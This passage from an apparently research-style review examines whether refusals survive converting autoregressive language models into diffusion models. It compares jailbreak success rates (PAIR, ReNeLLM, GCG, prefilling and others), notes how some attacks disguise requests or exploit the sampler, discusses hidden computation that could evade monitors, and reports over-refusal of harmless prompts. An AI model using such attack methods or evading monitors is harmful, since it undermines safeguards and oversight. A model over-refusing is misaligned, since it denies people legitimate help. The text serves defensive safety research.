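| Prefilling | HarmBench, first 160 | 64.0 | 69.6 | 47.5 | 46.3 | Jeung and colleagues |
| PAIR | HarmBench, all 400 | 2 | 33 | | | He and colleagues |
| ReNeLLM | HarmBench, all 400 | 6 | 44 | | | He and colleagues |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | HarmBench, all 400 | 1 | 8 | | | He and colleagues |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench, 100 | 8 | 18 | | | He and colleagues |
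| ReNeLLM | JailbreakBench, 100 | 11 | 63 | | | He and colleagues |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | JailbreakBench, 100 | 5 | 12 | | | He and colleagues |
| Ready-made jailbreak prompts | WildJailbreak | 3.3 | 24.0 | | | Li and colleagues |
| Mixed prompts, many of them jailbreaks | JailbreakBench, judge-comparison set | 7.3 | 27.3 | | | Li and colleagues |
| AutoDAN | AdvBench | 0.0 | 39.2 | | | Li and colleagues |

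*Harmful-response rate in per cent. Judges and sampler settings for Jeung and colleagues and He and colleagues are the same as for direct requests. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as judge, 128 tokens, 64 denoising steps and a temperature of 0.5.*

The rows from Jeung and colleagues are the most useful here because they include autoregressive models. Averaged over direct requests and the three jailbreaks, the attack success rate is 29.2 per cent for Dream, 27.4 for Qwen2.5, 33.8 for Llama-3.1 and about 55 for LLaDA. The most striking match between Dream and Qwen2.5 is on PAIR, which succeeded on 11.0 per cent of prompts with Dream and 11.9 with Qwen2.5, but on 42.5 per cent with Llama-3.1 and 77.5 with LLaDA.

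Dream and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct share only a pretrained ancestor, so any similarity they inherited from it must predate Qwen's safety training. They might, for example, recognise a reworded harmful request equally well because both learned from the same pretraining text. Their resemblance ought to be strongest under prefilling, but prefilling worked on 64.0 per cent of prompts with Dream and 47.5 per cent with Qwen2.5. This difference fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Dream-Instruct depends heavily on the opening of its response.

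He and colleagues argue that diffusion itself protects a model against these jailbreaks. The closest test of this claim compares Dream with Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of the same family, and Dream has no advantage on the average of the four tests above. He and colleagues compare their diffusion models with GPT-4o, but neither that comparison nor the one with LLaDA pairs a diffusion model with an autoregressive model of the same family.

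Dream's much lower rates in the paper by He and colleagues do not mean that it usually refused. Under ReNeLLM on HarmBench, the judge called only 6 per cent of Dream's answers harmful, but 84 per cent contained no refusal phrase. Under PAIR the figures were 2 and 61 per cent. Dream probably carried out the harmless part of the disguised task or reached its 128-token limit before producing anything dangerous. Jeung and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and found 41.5 per cent of Dream's answers harmful under ReNeLLM. They also used fewer prompts and may have used a different judge, so the longer limit is only one possible reason for the higher rate. The share of answers without a refusal phrase is more useful than the share judged harmful for checking whether refusals survived a conversion.

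Dream's WildJailbreak result probably overstates its safety for another reason. Unless Dream's developers filtered out the WildJailbreak examples in Tulu 3, the model was trained on prompts of the same kind as the test. LLaDA's developers have not described their safety data in comparable detail, so its 24.0 per cent may or may not reflect similar training.

Li and colleagues report 7.3 per cent for Dream on JailbreakBench, while He and colleagues report 0 for direct requests, because they used different parts of the benchmark. He and colleagues used its 100 plain requests, while Li and colleagues used the prompts its creators had collected for comparing judges, many of which are complete jailbreak prompts.

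Results for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, vary even more. Li and colleagues prepared their strings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reused them on the diffusion models. The attack failed on every AdvBench request for both LLaDA and Dream, but succeeded on about 8 per cent of HarmBench requests for LLaDA. He and colleagues ran the search against LLaDA-1.5, restricted to left-to-right generation, and succeeded on 16 per cent of JailbreakBench. Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, adapted the search to LLaDA and reached 33 per cent on 100 AdvBench questions. The attack seems to work better the more closely the search is fitted to the model, so the zeros on AdvBench are weak evidence of how well LLaDA and Dream refuse.

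Li and colleagues also tested MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, which builds on LLaDA, handles images as well as text, and was further trained extensively for long step-by-step reasoning. It gave harmful answers to 72.8 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts, three times LLaDA's rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning training, which included no dedicated safety training. The two models differ in too many ways to confirm that explanation, but the result resembles the loss of refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data causes in autoregressive chat models.

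### Over-refusal

Dream's low rates come with frequent refusals of harmless requests. Jeung and colleagues tested the models on the 70 longest prompts from a harmless subset of OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful but are not. LLaDA answered 55.7 per cent of them, LLaDA-1.5 answered 45.7 per cent, and Dream answered 14.3 per cent (ten prompts). With so few prompts, Dream's true rate could be between about 8 and 24 per cent, which is still far below LLaDA's.

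Some of Dream's lead on direct requests may therefore come from declining anything that looks suspicious. But a model can have a low harmful-response rate without over-refusing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26 to 40.7 per cent, and several models kept harmful compliance near zero. Airavata had the highest over-refusal rate but still gave harmful answers to 11.7 per cent of harmful prompts. Dream's refusals are at least effective against plain requests, while Airavata's often were not.

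Dream's high over-refusal rate is odd because Tulu 3 includes harmless prompts that look harmful, which are meant to prevent over-refusal. Dream's developers may have filtered some of them out, or the examples may have been too short to help with the longest prompts in OR-Bench. Some of the apparent refusals may also have been blank or confused replies, which would count the same way.

Nobody has published a corresponding figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these 70 prompts, or an over-refusal score for Fast-dLLM v2. The missing over-refusal score matters more, because Fast-dLLM v2 could have kept its harmful-response rate at 7 per cent while becoming much more or much less willing to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the existing comparison would not show it.

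### Dream-Base and DiffuLLaMA

Two of the teams discussed here attribute Dream's low rates to inheritance from Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues speculate that Dream may have inherited that model's mature safety alignment, and suggest that an already aligned model is a safer starting point for conversion. Dumitrescu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source of both Dream and Fast-dLLM v2, and base their case for inheritance on the models' internal units. They are right about the source of Fast-dLLM v2 but almost certainly wrong about Dream's, because Ye and colleagues converted the base checkpoint.

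Wang and colleagues' measurements of Dream before and after instruction tuning support the other explanation. Instruction tuning lowered the rate from 66.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent, so nearly all of the finished model's harmlessness on these prompts appeared after conversion. Some of the change may come from the model understanding requests better, since a base model can respond to a harmful question with more questions or unrelated text. But such responses would make Dream-Base look safer than it is, so the measured drop would understate the effect of instruction tuning.

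Dream-Base's rate of 66.5 per cent also looks ordinary for a model without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B had a similar rate in Qi and colleagues' tests, although those used different prompts and a different judge. Without a matching test of the Qwen2.5-7B base checkpoint, we can't tell whether conversion changed the small tendency to refuse that Qwen had picked up from pretraining text.

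There appears to be no published harmful-response rate or refusal rate for DiffuLLaMA. None of the papers above tested it, and because it was not instruction-tuned, it is an unlikely choice for a chatbot safety benchmark. The best available guess comes from its source model, the base version of Llama 2 7B, for which Qi and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of 68.6 per cent. If a test of DiffuLLaMA found a far lower rate, poor answers would be a likelier cause than learned refusals, but someone would have to read the responses to find out.

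## DiffusionGemma compared with Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma is the clearest public test case for whether safety training survives conversion. Google DeepMind started from the final post-trained weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, released both models openly, and measured the converted weights in both autoregressive and diffusion mode. Ability scores fell by about 9 points on average, with roughly half of the drop coming from the conversion training and half from the diffusion sampler. Nobody appears to have published refusal measurements for the original model and for the converted weights in both modes.

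### The two training stages

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model to denoise blocks of 256 tokens corrupted with the uniform noise described earlier. They also added a small self-conditioning component, which has 7.8 million of the model's 25.2 billion parameters. After each denoising step, this component passes a blend of the currently likely tokens to the next step, so the model doesn't have to work from the noisy text alone.

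According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model scored well without reasoning after a moderate amount of training. Thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, needed much more training because the reasoning often collapsed into stutters and loops. Refusing a plainly harmful request takes a short answer and little reasoning, so this ability would probably return early in training. Borderline requests, where the model has to work out whether to help, may depend more on the later training.

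The developers call the second stage SD·RL, for sampler distillation and reinforcement learning. A reward scored the model's answers, and a single objective trained the model to produce higher-scoring answers in fewer denoising steps. The developers found that the model still got faster when training continued after the reward had levelled off.

This stage also cut the length of the outputs nearly in half. With reasoning on, the finished model wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer across seven benchmarks, compared with about 7,200 for Gemma 4. Refusal tests need to account for this, because a shorter answer to a harmful request contains less detail and a judge may rate it as less harmful even if the model was just as likely to comply.

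The two stages together used less than 10 per cent as many tokens as Gemma 4's training, and the developers say the first was comparatively short because of their computing budget. That could still be enough training to remove refusals.

DiffusionGemma may also be an unusual case. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, describes it as the only diffusion language model known to its authors that combines uniform noise with block-by-block generation. Conversion could affect refusals differently in a masked model such as Dream.

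### Whether the training data included safety examples

Google DeepMind has not published the contents of the fine-tuning data, but it adapted the reinforcement-learning data from Gemma 4's recipe. It also lists "data-mixture decisions" inherited from Gemma 4 among the reasons DiffusionGemma scores lower than that model. If that phrase covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the conversion data had roughly the same ingredients as Gemma 4's own training data, including any safety examples.

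Those ingredients are only partly public. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering unsafe or toxic model outputs out of the post-training data, and mentions but doesn't explain "train-time mitigations" that bring the model into line with the company's safety policies. The developers also added examples of refusals to reduce hallucinations, teaching the model to decline when it would otherwise make something up. These examples keep the model using phrases like "I can't answer that", though in response to prompts very different from harmful requests.

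Filtering alone would not have protected DiffusionGemma's refusals, because it removes examples of a model helping with harmful requests but doesn't add examples of a model refusing them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless datasets eliminated refusals. If DiffusionGemma still refuses, either something in its training mixture rewarded refusing or the refusals it inherited were harder to remove than those of the Llama and Qwen models in that study.

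The mixture most likely contained safety data. Google DeepMind had such data, had a reason to use it, and says that internal safety teams took part in the development. If so, a good refusal score for DiffusionGemma would show that refusals survive a conversion that keeps training on the same kind of data as the source model. It would be much weaker evidence that refusals survive when a developer downloads a chat model and converts it on public mathematics and code.

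### What the conversion cost in ability

The table shows how much of each loss comes from training and how much from the sampler, using the three-arm method described earlier. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and in Tau2 Retail the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | Converted, autoregressive mode | Converted, diffusion mode | Lost in training | Lost to the sampler |
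|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| IFEval | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Tau2 Retail | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Average of 19 benchmarks, with reasoning | 81.6 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Average of 19 benchmarks, without reasoning | 75.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | not published | not published | not published | unknown | unknown |

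*Scores out of 100, with reasoning on unless the row says otherwise. The averages are simple means of the published scores and leave out Codeforces, which uses a rating. Losses come from unrounded figures.*

The total loss is 8.8 points both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, training and the sampler each account for about half of it. With reasoning off, training accounts for nearly three quarters. This may be because the sampler's errors build up over thousands of tokens of reasoning but accumulate less in a short answer. Most refusals are short, so the pattern without reasoning may apply better to them. If so, any damage to refusals would come mostly from training.

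A single row can be misleading. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so the 4.1 points lost in training amount to about one problem per run, and the 15.1 points lost to the sampler amount to four or five. The diffusion mode also has a known bug with images in which it sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning. This lowered its score on MMMU Pro, a test of image understanding, to 54.3 with reasoning on, compared with 66.0 with reasoning off. The same bug could affect a safety test that uses images, and the resulting formatting errors could be mistaken for a change in refusals.

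Although some scores fell after conversion, DiffusionGemma beat Gemma 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 11.0 to 8.7 per cent without tools, according to Google's model card for DiffusionGemma. With web search, it scored lower than Gemma 4, at 11.9 per cent against 17.2.

IFEval and Tau2 Retail are the benchmarks in the table most closely related to refusal. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, barely changed. Tau2 Retail requires the agent to follow a shop's written policy, which can mean refusing a customer's request, and the model lost 14 points on it, 10 of them in training. The Tau2 Retail score also depends on calling the right tools over a long conversation, so the drop may have nothing to do with refusing. It does show that conversion can badly damage a behaviour while the IFEval score stays near its ceiling.

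DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode works well even though the developers report only a denoising loss for the first stage of training. The converted weights kept most of Gemma 4's skill at next-token prediction, so much of what the source model had learned must still be there. This doesn't show that the link from a harmful prompt to a refusal also survived, because a model can keep its general knowledge and still lose its refusals.

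### The missing refusal figures

The developers have not published a refusal rate for any of the three arms. None of the 20 benchmarks in the DiffusionGemma report measures refusals or harmful content, and its appendices contain no such measurements. Google DeepMind's account of Gemma 4 has a section on safety evaluation, but that section contains no rates.

Google's published safety results for DiffusionGemma are statements on its model card. Google writes that the model produced "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters, that it is significantly safer than Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, the version for mobile devices, and that unjustified refusals stayed low. The policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google does not report the rates, prompts or judges, and compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 only by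 saying that both improve on the older models.

According to the card, the low number of violations held "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Gemma 4 report, and Gemma 4 comes in five sizes. Google seems to have adapted the passage from its Gemma 4 documentation, so the passage is weak evidence of DiffusionGemma's test results, though Google may well have run the same tests on it.

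DiffusionGemma could also be clearly safer than Gemma 3, as the model card claims, and still be twice as easy to jailbreak as Gemma 4. In Mitra's automated search for jailbreaks, attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against Gemma 3 as against Gemma 4.

Google is not unusual in this. *BYOD* (2026), which presents an efficient conversion method, warns that converted models inherit unsafe behaviours from their source models and training data, and reports task performance "rather than claiming safety or deployment readiness". The disclaimer is fair, but it does not cover the risk that a converted model can also lose its source's safeguards.

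### Independent tests

In a small hackathon test with 60 StrongREJECT prompts and a single seed, DiffusionGemma refused nearly all of the direct requests and was about as weak as Gemma 4 against one long-known kind of jailbreak. The test makes a collapse in safety alignment very unlikely, because a loss like that of Guo and colleagues' Qwen model would be obvious in 60 prompts, but a rise of a few percentage points in harmful answers would not. DiffusionGemma may have inherited the jailbreak weakness from Gemma 4, but many chat models have it, so it would probably have appeared anyway.

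Mitra's study is much larger, but it doesn't include DiffusionGemma or the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma came from. Three of the study's findings would still help anyone who wanted to compare the two models.

Attacks on Gemma 4 had success rates at or near zero in four categories of harm, but attacks that asked for misinformation succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time. Misinformation is not among the five kinds of content in Google's list. Conversion could hardly lower the rates that are already near zero but could easily raise them, and noise in the other categories might hide such an increase in an overall average.

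The study's two judges agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 96.2 per cent of cases, but they agreed only weakly on whether it was harmful, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A comparison of DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 would therefore be more reliable if it used refusal as its main measure and harm as a secondary one.

When Mitra replayed attacks built for one Gemma generation on another, only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent produced harmful answers, depending on the pair of generations. Replaying Gemma 4 attacks on DiffusionGemma could therefore test directly whether it inherited its refusals from Gemma 4. If it did, it should also have inherited many of the particular gaps in them, and the attacks should work far more often than they did between generations. If it mostly learned to refuse again during conversion, it should share fewer of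 those gaps. No one seems to have tried this test.

Mitra also has a hypothesis about why Gemma 3 was 14.7 points easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2. Gemma 3 was the first generation to handle images, and the changes to its architecture may have disrupted what safety training had taught the model about text. The hypothesis is unproven, and the two generations differ in many other ways. If it is right, changing the architecture can weaken safety even when developers safety-train the model afterwards, and moving from next-token prediction to diffusion is a larger change than adding images.

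In a Google DeepMind study, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionGemma is about as monitorable as Gemma 4. Monitorability is how much a second model can learn about the first one's behaviour by reading its written reasoning. A developer might use the second model to catch the first one cheating or following malicious instructions.

DiffusionGemma passes lists of numbers as well as words between denoising steps. If nobody can read the numbers, it can do up to 28.6 times as much hidden sequential computation as Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues limited what is passed on to the eight most probable tokens at each position, without lowering benchmark scores. If those tokens count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. The researchers warn that the result depends on design choices specific to DiffusionGemma, and that a large amount of reinforcement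 learning on outcomes could undo it.

Monitorability differs from refusal, since a model can reason legibly about a harmful request and then answer it. The study is relevant here mostly because it used the right source model and ran both models on the same tests. It did not compare refusals, though the researchers could have done so with little extra work, as could anyone else with the hardware to run two open models.

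### Do capabilities carry over better than alignment?

AI safety researchers have long worried that a model's capabilities carry over to new conditions better than its alignment does. They reason that abilities support each other and almost every task rewards them, so they survive a change of conditions or quickly recover from it. Good behaviour has no comparable support, so a model can lose it while staying competent. In a small-scale example, Guo and colleagues' Qwen model lost most of its refusals but little of its general knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data.

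The same thing seems likely to happen during conversion. DiffusionGemma's second stage kept restoring the abilities it rewarded, such as mathematics and coding, but it helped refusals only if the data happened to include them. On that reasoning, DiffusionGemma should have lost more safety than ability.

The limited evidence on direct requests points the other way. DiffusionGemma scored 8.8 points lower than Gemma 4 on average in ability tests, but the hackathon test found that it refused direct requests nearly as often. Fast-dLLM v2 likewise gave harmful answers about as often as its source model. But this comparison is unfair because it sets difficult ability tests against easy refusals. DiffusionGemma's ability losses were on difficult tasks. On GSM8K, whose word problems are easy for a model of this size, it scored 96.3 against 96.7 for Gemma 4. Refusing a plain request for bomb-making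 instructions is similarly easy. Disguised or borderline requests would be a harder test, comparable to AIME, but no published study compares the two models on a broad set of them.

When scores are close to 100 per cent, a small drop in percentage points can also hide a large relative increase in failures. On IFEval, the score fell from 98.7 to 97.4, which doubled the failure rate from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. This hardly matters for ability, but a similar change would matter for safety, because a model whose refusal rate fell from 98 to 96 per cent would let through twice as many harmful requests. The hackathon test was far too small to detect a change of that size.

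Other work shows that abilities can transfer well from autoregressive to diffusion models. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of the base Qwen2.5-7B from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to isolate the changes made by Alibaba's post-training. They scaled this difference and added it to the base version of Dream, without further training. Dream's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 19.4 points.

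The transplant worked even though diffusion training had moved Dream's weights far from Qwen's. In a controlled version of the experiment, Qin and colleagues trained Dream and Qwen on the same mathematics data and compared the resulting weight changes. The changes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.009 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one), but inside the diffusion model they shifted the hidden states in noticeably similar ways. Comparing the weights of a source and a converted model may therefore reveal little about which behaviours survived.

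Alibaba's post-training also taught Qwen to refuse, so the same transplant should have carried some of that training into Dream-Base. Qin and colleagues tested instruction-following, mathematics, coding and medical questions, but not refusals. Dream-Base answers about two thirds of StrongREJECT's harmful requests. If adding Alibaba's changes lowered that rate as effectively as it raised the mathematics score, it would be good evidence that refusals transfer from autoregressive to diffusion models as well as abilities do. If only the mathematics improved, it would be the clearest support yet from a conversion for the worry that safety alignment does not survive.

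## Whether the weights or the sampler decide

Whether a converted model refuses a request depends on its weights, which set the probability of each token, and on its sampler, which uses those probabilities to generate text. When refusals drop, a developer needs to know which is responsible, because changing a sampler setting takes minutes and repairing the weights takes more training. Without published refusal rates for the same converted weights in both autoregressive and diffusion mode, the evidence comes from studies of models' internal states and from experiments that change only the sampler.

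### Refusal units shared with Qwen2.5

Dumitrescu and colleagues found that a small set of internal units tied to refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also controls refusals in Dream-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2. They conclude that converted models inherit their source models' safety mechanism. That may be true of Fast-dLLM v2 but is almost certainly not true of Dream, whose source checkpoint had no safety training.

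The shared units are more likely to be features that Qwen2.5 formed in pretraining, before Alibaba and Dream's developers each trained it further. The work on shallow alignment suggests that safety training mostly links harmful prompts to a way of declining that the model already has. If so, Alibaba and Dream's developers each made that link with their own data, and they could easily have ended up using the same pretrained features.

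Qin and colleagues' comparison of weight changes in Dream and Qwen fits this explanation, since it suggests that separate training runs on related models can produce similar internal features in different ways.

The units might be necessary for any coherent answer, but Dumitrescu and colleagues report that general ability depends on them very little. Another possible explanation is that the two models learned from similar refusals, since chatbot refusals sound much alike. That would explain the similar wording, but the units also sit in the same places in both networks, which requires a common ancestor.

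Dream therefore works as an accidental control for Fast-dLLM v2. If Dream, which inherited no safety training, shares refusal units with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then shared units in Fast-dLLM v2 don't show that it inherited safety training. Better evidence would be Fast-dLLM v2 matching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more closely than Dream does. Testing the Qwen2.5-7B base checkpoint and Dream-Base would show whether the units already respond to harmful requests before refusal training.

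### Other comparisons of internal states

Goel and colleagues compared the general structure of Dream, Qwen2.5 and LLaDA. They found that in Dream and Qwen2.5 the hidden states change substantially with each new token at every layer, while in LLaDA this happens mainly in the later layers. When they removed two layers from each model, Qwen2.5 kept 35 to 75 per cent of its benchmark performance, depending on the task, Dream kept 61 to 81 per cent, and LLaDA lost none. Dream's structure is still much like that of Qwen2.5, its source, which makes it plausible that features for harm and refusal stayed where they were. The study didn't measure refusals, so it can't confirm this.

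Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied refusal directly in LLaDA, which is not a converted model. They found that a single direction in its hidden states largely controls whether it refuses, and that the same direction works for English and Chinese prompts. The direction had no measurable effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, which they take as a sign that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture.

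I doubt that the experiment can show this. LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect a direction in one to mean anything in the other, however they generate text. A direction from one autoregressive model would probably fail in an unrelated autoregressive model too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Fast-dLLM v2 would make a much better pair, because Fast-dLLM v2 was converted from Qwen and every direction had the same meaning in both when the conversion began. If Qwen's refusal direction still worked in Fast-dLLM v2, the conversion would have left at least that part of the representation in place. There seems to be no published test of this.

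### What the prompt settles before any text appears

The weights determine much of the model's refusal behavior before the sampler selects any tokens. In LLaDA, Shnaidman and colleagues traced most of the refusal direction's effect to the hidden states at the prompt, while those at the response contributed much less. The first denoising step also mattered far more than any later one.

Results from detectors that read hidden states suggest the same conclusion. *Beyond the Prompt*, a paper on detecting jailbreaks in diffusion models, reports an average harmful-response rate of 63.3 per cent with no defence. A detector that read only the prompt's hidden states lowered the rate to 11.3 per cent, and one that also read the states at the blank response positions, before the model had written any tokens, lowered it to 3.3 per cent. In autoregressive models, Howard and colleagues trained a simple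 classifier on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. It sorted prompts about as accurately as a check of the first words the model wrote.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. These results show that the weights produce a representation of the prompt that includes whether it is harmful. They don't show what happens when the model gives refusal and compliance similar probabilities, where the sampler has more influence.

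### Drawing two tokens at once

Suppose "I cannot" and "Sure, here" are a model's only possible openings for some harmful request, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An autoregressive model draws the first token, then draws the second conditioned on the first. If the first is "I", the second must be "cannot", so the model refuses with probability 0.9 and never mixes the two openings.

A diffusion sampler that fills both positions in one step draws each token without seeing the other. The first position is "I" with probability 0.9 and the second is "cannot" with probability 0.9, so a full refusal has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. "Sure, here" has probability 0.01. The remaining 0.18 goes to the mixtures "I here" and "Sure, cannot", which the model itself would never write one token at a time. With k tokens drawn together and a refusal probability of p, the chance of a mixture is

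$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With four tokens, this is 34 per cent for p = 0.9 but only 4 per cent for p = 0.99, so drawing tokens in parallel poses little risk to a model that strongly favours refusal.

Samplers usually don't keep every token they draw. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026), a paper on fairness in diffusion models, lists three controls that autoregressive decoding lacks: the number of tokens kept per step, the rule for choosing them, and the block length. The table shows the results of different rules on the two-token example and on a disguised request that the same model refuses with probability 0.3.

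| How the sampler fills the two positions | Direct request: refusal / compliance / mixture | Disguised request: refusal / compliance / mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, left to right | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0 | 0.30 / 0.70 / 0 |
| Draws both and keeps both | 0.81 / 0.01 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Draws both, keeps one at random, redraws the other | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0 | 0.30 / 0.70 / 0 |
| Draws both, keeps the more probable one, redraws the other | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.91 / 0 |

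Dream and LLaDA usually keep the more probable token, which exaggerates tendencies already in the weights. Likely refusals become nearly certain, and unlikely ones become even rarer. A sampler could therefore make the same converted model look safer than its source on direct requests but less safe on jailbreaks.

Greedy decoding can also go wrong. Suppose the possible openings are "I cannot" (0.3), "I won't" (0.3) and "Sure, here" (0.4). An autoregressive model picks "I" (0.6 in total) and then refuses, but a sampler that fills both positions at once picks "I" and "here". Now suppose the refusals are "I cannot" and "We cannot", at 0.3 each. The autoregressive model starts with "Sure," and complies. A diffusion sampler that keeps its most confident prediction first keeps "cannot" (0.6) and then has to build a refusal around it.

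### How later steps repair or worsen a mixture

What happens to "I here" depends on whether the sampler can still change it. Under plain masking both words stay, and the model has to continue from them, perhaps with "I here explain how" or "I here must decline". If the sampler can blank out or re-randomise a token, keeping "I" and redrawing "here" gives "I cannot", while keeping "here" and redrawing "I" gives "Sure, here". The token that is kept therefore determines whether the model refuses or complies. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* reports that an affirmative token appearing midway through denoising can steer the remaining steps towards a harmful answer, even in a safety-trained model.

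Two groups nevertheless attribute much of diffusion models' safety to the sampler. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared how refusals develop step by step under autoregressive and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the choice between the two plays a central role in safety, distinct from that of the model's learned representations.

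Their main tool is a signal that tracks refusal-related internal states at every generation step. In harmful generations, the signal reveals a pattern they call incomplete internal recovery, in which the internal state moves part of the way back towards refusal but the text shows no sign of this. A jailbreak detector built on the signal uses less than a hundredth of the computation of existing defences and also works on attacks it was not trained on.

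He and colleagues offer a more specific account, in which denoising progressively suppresses unsafe text. While attacking LLaDA-1.5, they saw fragments such as "Sure" in early steps that had given way to a refusal by the end. LLaDA doesn't normally change a token it has kept, so these were presumably provisional predictions that the sampler discarded. To measure the trend, they define a distance from safety at each step t,

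$$D(x_t, S) = 1 - P[x_t \in S]$$

where S is the set of safe responses. They estimate it by drawing several samples at each step and counting the share that contain no phrase from a list typical of refusals. Averaged over 100 JailbreakBench prompts, the distance fell as denoising went on.

They then assume that every step multiplies the distance by some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1, or shrinks it further. If an attack leaves the distance at no more than δ with t* steps to go, the final distance satisfies

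$$D(x_0, S) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

With δ = 0.5 and a factor of 0.95 at every step, 32 steps would bring the distance down to about 0.10.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption, because the formula only multiplies it out. The assumption also fails for one of the paper's own attacks, ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task. The distance stayed high throughout that attack.

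The measurement has a weakness too, because some of the fall in distance may only reflect the text becoming coherent. Early samples are taken while the text is still mostly blank, and many of their tokens are drawn independently, so refusal phrases will often be broken. In the two-token example, a search for "I cannot" finds it 81 per cent of the time when the sampler draws both words together and 90 per cent when it draws them in turn, though the model's tendency to refuse is the same.

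He and colleagues also contrast their 16 per cent success rate against LLaDA-1.5 with the roughly 50 per cent reported for Llama-3-8B. This comparison is weak evidence about diffusion because the two models have different weights and the left-to-right restriction in their test removes much of what distinguishes a diffusion sampler.

### Greedy selection and lost refusal signals

Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the standard sampler. They examined LLaDA's internal layers during the first three denoising steps and found that, for jailbreak prompts, a late layer gave high probability to "sorry" at some positions and to "Here" at others, much like the mixture in the example. The sampler then keeps the most confident predictions, so it discards the refusal words if the compliant words are slightly more probable.

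To test this, they replaced confidence-based selection with random selection, using the same weights. The harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was about 10 points higher with the confidence rule. This is consistent in direction with the table above, where random selection raises the refusal rate for a disguised request from 0.09 to 0.30. But random selection also made the text less fluent, and a judge may rate a muddled answer as safe. Li and colleagues' remedy adds randomness only in the early steps and phases it out. Their full defence lowered the average harmful-response rate across six attacks from 47.9 to 14.7 per cent, but it also includes a component that checks finished blocks and rewrites unsafe ones, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to the change of selection rule.

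They also forced the word "Sorry" into the first position at different steps. Earlier insertions helped more, with an early one lowering the harmful-response rate by about 23 points more than one in the middle. Wang and colleagues found the same in Dream and LLaDA by keeping a refusal word as soon as it became the model's top prediction at a chosen step. The benefit was mostly gone after step 8 in the base models and after steps 16 to 32 in the instruction-tuned models.

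Wang and colleagues then tracked refusal words in the first 16 positions of each response, without intervening. They recorded whether a refusal word ever became the top prediction, whether the sampler kept one, and how long the signal lasted.

| Model and outcome | Refusal word became the top prediction (%) | Sampler kept a refusal word (%) | Average duration of the signal (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
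| LLaDA-Instruct, unsafe answers | 98.0 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| LLaDA-Instruct, safe answers | 100.0 | 98.0 | 21.3 |
| Dream-Instruct, unsafe answers | 96.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Dream-Instruct, safe answers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 18.8 |

Wang and colleagues define a refusal signal loosely, so the 98 per cent does not prove that LLaDA nearly refused almost every harmful request it answered and that the sampler discarded the refusals. Their list of refusal words for Dream includes "really", "Important" and "information", which often appear in compliant answers. They count a signal as lasting while the refusal words have a combined probability of more than about 0.6 per cent in LLaDA or 0.2 per cent in Dream. These thresholds are high compared with the probabilities on harmless prompts, but a model can exceed them and still be far more likely to comply.

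The weights and the sampler both contribute to these failures. The weights gave refusal words less probability, and for fewer steps, in unsafe answers than in safe ones, and the sampler then followed the stronger signal. Dream's pattern is close to LLaDA's, with slightly shorter signals, so these results don't suggest that conversion from an autoregressive model makes refusal signals unusually fragile. Signals inherited from the autoregressive model might behave differently, though.

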